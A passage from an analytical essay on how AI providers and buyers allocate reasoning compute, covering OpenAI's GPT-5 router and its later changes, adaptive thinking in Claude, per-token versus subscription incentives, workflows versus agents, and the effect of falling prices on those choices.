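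In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 as a pair of models with a router that chose between them. According to *Introducing GPT-5*, an efficient model answered most questions and a deeper reasoning model handled the harder ones. The router's choice depended on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed, and requests such as "think hard about this", according to the *GPT-5 System Card*. OpenAI kept training the router on signals including when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and whether answers were correct. The router was therefore a compiled control rule that OpenAI kept updating.

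OpenAI doesn't list computing cost among the signals it used to train the router, though it may have used it anyway. If it didn't, the router would have learned from users who mostly paid a flat fee or nothing. These users prefer the better answer regardless of how many tokens it took, so the router would send too many questions to the reasoning model unless users disliked the wait.

Fortune (2025) reported that developers complained of degraded performance after GPT-5 launched, and that many people blamed the router, which sent some questions to a weaker model. Many users had assumed that GPT-5 was a single model. Experts still thought that routing could be the future as models use more resources.

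OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record what happened next:

| Date | Change | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Ends automatic switching to the reasoning model on the free plan and on Go, the lowest paid tier | More choice |
| January–February 2026 | Cuts the default thinking time twice | Users prefer faster responses; further testing |
| March 2026 | Moves automatic switching into a settings menu | A simpler model menu |
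| September 2026 | Ends automatic switching on the Plus and Pro plans, except for safety | None |

Subscribers to Plus and Pro now choose a thinking level themselves, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains.

It isn't safe to infer what cost pressure favours from how OpenAI's product works at one moment. The router in August 2025 would suggest that it favours runtime self-direction, but the same reasoning thirteen months later would suggest a fixed default. Some changes are also accidental. When OpenAI shortened the default thinking time on 10 January 2026, it mistakenly shortened the "Extended" setting too, and didn't restore it until 4 February. Anyone studying the product in between might have looked for an economic reason for the shorter setting.

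### Models that set their own thinking length

OpenAI had planned to merge the two GPT-5 models into one, and took a step toward this in November 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the fast model could now decide when to think before responding, and the reasoning model matched its thinking time more closely to each question. A router still chose between them, but some of its work had moved inside the models, so ending automatic switching would not necessarily remove that work.

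OpenAI told developers that GPT-5.1 kept working on difficult tasks but used fewer tokens on straightforward ones, which meant "lower token bills". It quoted the investment firm Balyasny Asset Management, which found the model two to three times faster than GPT-5 and said it used about half as many tokens as leading competitors at similar or better quality. But OpenAI chose which customers to quote, and a comparison with other companies' models can't isolate the effect of letting the model set its own thinking length.

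Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has gone further by dropping the fixed budget of thinking tokens that developers used to give Claude. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* states that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer accepts such a budget and that the model decides when and how much to think. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, which also offers Claude, lists the same restriction for Claude Mythos Preview and warns that two older models will also lose fixed budgets. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* recommends adaptive thinking for workloads that mix trivial and complex requests, where a selector can help most.

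This widespread adoption of self-direction reveals little about what buyers prefer, because a developer who wants Opus 4.7 to think can't choose a fixed thinking budget. AWS notes that Claude almost always thinks when effort is left at the default level. Unless a developer lowers that level, most of any saving therefore has to come from thinking for less time on easier requests.

OpenAI chose the opposite default for developers. The software developer Simon Willison noted on his weblog that GPT-5.1's reasoning effort defaulted to "none", which suits uses where delay matters. The other company's model reasoned almost every time by default, though both companies charge developers for tokens. If cost alone decided the design, their defaults would probably be closer.

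### Who pays for the tokens

A seller and its customers can want different amounts of computing from the same service. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and asks 600 questions in that time. As in the shop's example, a short run costs the seller 1 cent and a long run 10 cents. Using long runs for every question would cost $60, three times the fee. Using them for a fifth of the questions and short runs for the rest would cost $16.80, and using only short runs would cost $6. The subscriber gets none of the saving unless the seller lowers its fee or raises its limits.

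A right answer worth 50 cents to the subscriber may also be worth only a fraction of a cent to the seller, because it slightly raises the chance that the subscriber stays. The software company had no use for a selector when a right answer was worth less than 15 cents, so a seller of flat subscriptions may have no use for one even when its customers would.

OpenAI's treatment of its free users fits this explanation. Switching them to the reasoning model added computing that they didn't pay for, and OpenAI stopped doing it in December 2025. In August 2026, it moved free and Go users to GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, and announced unlimited text chats for them. This arrangement is close to running the cheap procedure on everything, with a button for the exceptions. OpenAI does earn some money from these users through the advertisements it began showing on both plans in February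 2026, and it hasn't said that cost was the reason for either change.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* says that ChatGPT can still add reasoning automatically on the Business plan, and that this may use up the customer's reasoning allowance. Customers who exceed their included usage can buy credits to continue some kinds of work. Automatic reasoning therefore remains on a plan where the customer may bear its cost, but is gone from plans where OpenAI probably bore more of it. The difference may have another explanation, though. Plus and Pro also limit reasoning, and a company may prefer automatic reasoning because it doesn't want to teach every employee when to ask for more.

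OpenAI rations computing most obviously through usage limits, which apply regardless of the question. When GPT-5 users reached their limits, smaller versions of the models handled their remaining questions. On the $200 Pro plan, a subscriber who uses up the weekly allowance for the strongest model now gets an older one at medium effort. This rule gives the most computing to the earliest questions, as happened when models worked through exam questions in order until their tokens ran out.

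A company that charges by the token has a different incentive. Suppose it charges 10 cents for a long run that costs it 5 cents, and 1 cent for a short run that costs it half a cent. Its gross profit is 4.5 cents lower each time its model chooses the short run. The company may still want the model to save tokens, because customers could otherwise move to a cheaper competitor. If its computers are fully occupied, it can also sell the freed capacity to someone else. When OpenAI advertised lower token bills to developers, it was presumably responding more to its customers' costs than to its own.

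### Workflows and agents

Developers face a similar choice when a job has several steps. In December 2024, Anthropic published advice that distinguishes workflows, in which the developer's code sets the path the model follows, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and chooses its own tools.

Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* describes the three workflow patterns the company sees most often in production: steps in a fixed order, steps that run in parallel, and a loop that evaluates an output and sends it back for improvement. The loop can run longer on some inputs than on others, so it is a compiled control rule.

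Anthropic advises developers to start with the simplest solution, which may mean building neither a workflow nor an agent, because both often take more time and money in return for better performance. It recommends workflows, which are predictable and consistent, for well-defined tasks, and agents for tasks that need flexibility. Willison, in *Building effective agents*, called the warning about complexity sensible. The advice is more credible because Anthropic sells tokens and would sell fewer if developers built simpler systems.

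In 2024, *Agentless* and *AI Agents That Matter* supported this caution by reporting cases in which simple pipelines matched agents for less money. But models have improved a great deal since then, and a pipeline that made up for the weaknesses of a 2024 agent may no longer have that advantage.

More recent work doesn't settle how fixed workflows compare with agents. Trooskens and colleagues' fixed workflow for invoices matched a language model that wasn't working as an agent. Malik reported savings at Microsoft without a controlled comparison, and Dahal and colleagues compared two kinds of agent. None of these studies provides the success rates and costs per task that a buyer would need for a workflow and an agent built on the same model.

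With such figures, the buyer should look at the cost of each additional success. Suppose a workflow completes 60% of tasks at 30 cents per attempt, and an agent completes 70% at $1.50 per attempt (made-up figures again). For every hundred tasks, the agent costs $120 more and completes ten more, so each extra success costs $12. If a completed task is worth less than $12, the workflow is the better choice, even when the task is worth more than the agent's average cost of $2.14 per completed task.

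The buyer could also run the workflow first and call the agent only when it fails. If failures are easy to detect and the agent can complete a quarter of the failed tasks, the combination completes 70% of tasks at an average of 90 cents. Each extra success then costs $6. This works well for software with automatic tests, but less well for written reports, which someone has to read to judge.

### What falling prices do to the stakes

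A company could be right to build a workflow now and replace it with an agent a year later, even if its tasks stay the same. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compiled current and past prices for running benchmarks and found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of five to ten a year. At that rate, the $12 threshold for choosing the agent would fall to between $1.20 and $2.40 after one year.

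Falling prices also reduce what a selector can save. MetaCtrl, the trained controller described earlier, cut one model's token use by 47%. A buyer who waited about four to five months for prices to fall by half would save slightly more. The controller would still reduce the bill by the same proportion at the lower prices, but a team that spends six months building one should estimate its savings using the prices at the end of that period.

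Some of the price decline comes from better hardware and competition between sellers, so not every operator benefits from all of it. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold fall per year to more efficient algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the same price data and gives a rate of 3.22, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. A company that runs open models on hardware it already owns benefits mainly from the algorithmic part of the decline. At a rate of 3.22, its costs would halve in about seven months, and the interval gives a range of four to nineteen months.

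By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues find that the price of running frontier models is rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models are larger and do more reasoning. Everyday questions may not need all that reasoning, so the cost of answering them could rise more slowly than the cost of running benchmarks.

The two trends combine in the software company's example. Its costly procedure answered 97% of easy questions and 80% of hard ones correctly, at 10 cents a question. After a year, the same performance might cost 1.5 cents. Suppose a new frontier procedure gets 99% and 95% right for 30 cents, three times the old price. If a right answer is worth $1, the new procedure costs 28.5 cents more per question but adds only 2 cents of value on an easy question and 15 cents on a hard one. The company should therefore run the older procedure on every question, and it doesn't need a selector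 to choose between the two.

If a right answer is worth $10, the new procedure is worth its price on hard questions but not on easy ones, and perfect selection adds 6.8 cents of value per question. A selector between these two procedures can help only if a right answer is worth between $1.90 and $14.25. A year earlier, with the original two procedures, the range was 15 cents to $4.50. Rationing still matters, but for more valuable questions. A shop that handles routine enquiries may no longer need a selector, while a firm that uses frontier models for legal or engineering work may need one more than before.

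### Separating cost from other causes

Cost is hard to identify as the reason for a design change because using fewer tokens also shortens the wait. OpenAI attributed its cut in thinking time to users' preference for speed, which is plausible, but the cut would also have reduced its computing bill. In April 2026, it introduced "Fast answers" for common questions when ChatGPT has a high-confidence answer ready. This resembles preparing stored procedures and probably saves computing, though OpenAI again mentions only speed. Some customers will evidently pay more for speed. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a $500-a-month plan that includes a faster service for GPT-6 Astra, its strongest model at the time, although the plan also has a larger usage allowance.

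Safety concerns can lead a company to use more computing. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, said the company was testing a system that could switch sensitive and emotional conversations to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed to handle them with extra care. When OpenAI ended automatic switching for Plus and Pro a year later, it kept the right to switch for safety, perhaps partly because of concern about liability. The automatic switching that remains on those plans is not meant to save tokens.

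Companies also adopt agents for other reasons. Gwern expected agents to displace tools because people want results, not just advice. A company that uses an agent to replace an hour of an employee's work can accept a much larger computing bill, even if the agent chooses its computations badly. Another company might choose a workflow because its auditors want to know the steps in advance, even though an agent would cost less per completed task.

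Overnight jobs can help separate the effect of cost from that of speed, because nobody is waiting for the answers. If customers who pay by the token still ask for short reasoning on these jobs, they are probably saving money. Changes in token prices can also help, as long as the model and its speed stay the same. If cost drives the design, developers should allow longer reasoning after a price cut and shorter reasoning after a rise. To test how much it matters who pays, a seller could charge a random group of subscribers separately for automatic reasoning and include it in the subscription fee for everyone else.

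Even clear evidence that cost drove a choice wouldn't prove that the choice was good. To test that, a company would have to give a random sample of its questions to a well-tuned fixed procedure and compare the results with its selector's. If about 90% of answers are right, roughly 3,500 questions in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference of two percentage points. OpenAI has said it runs ongoing experiments on the balance between quality and speed, but its release notes list the resulting changes without the measurements behind them.
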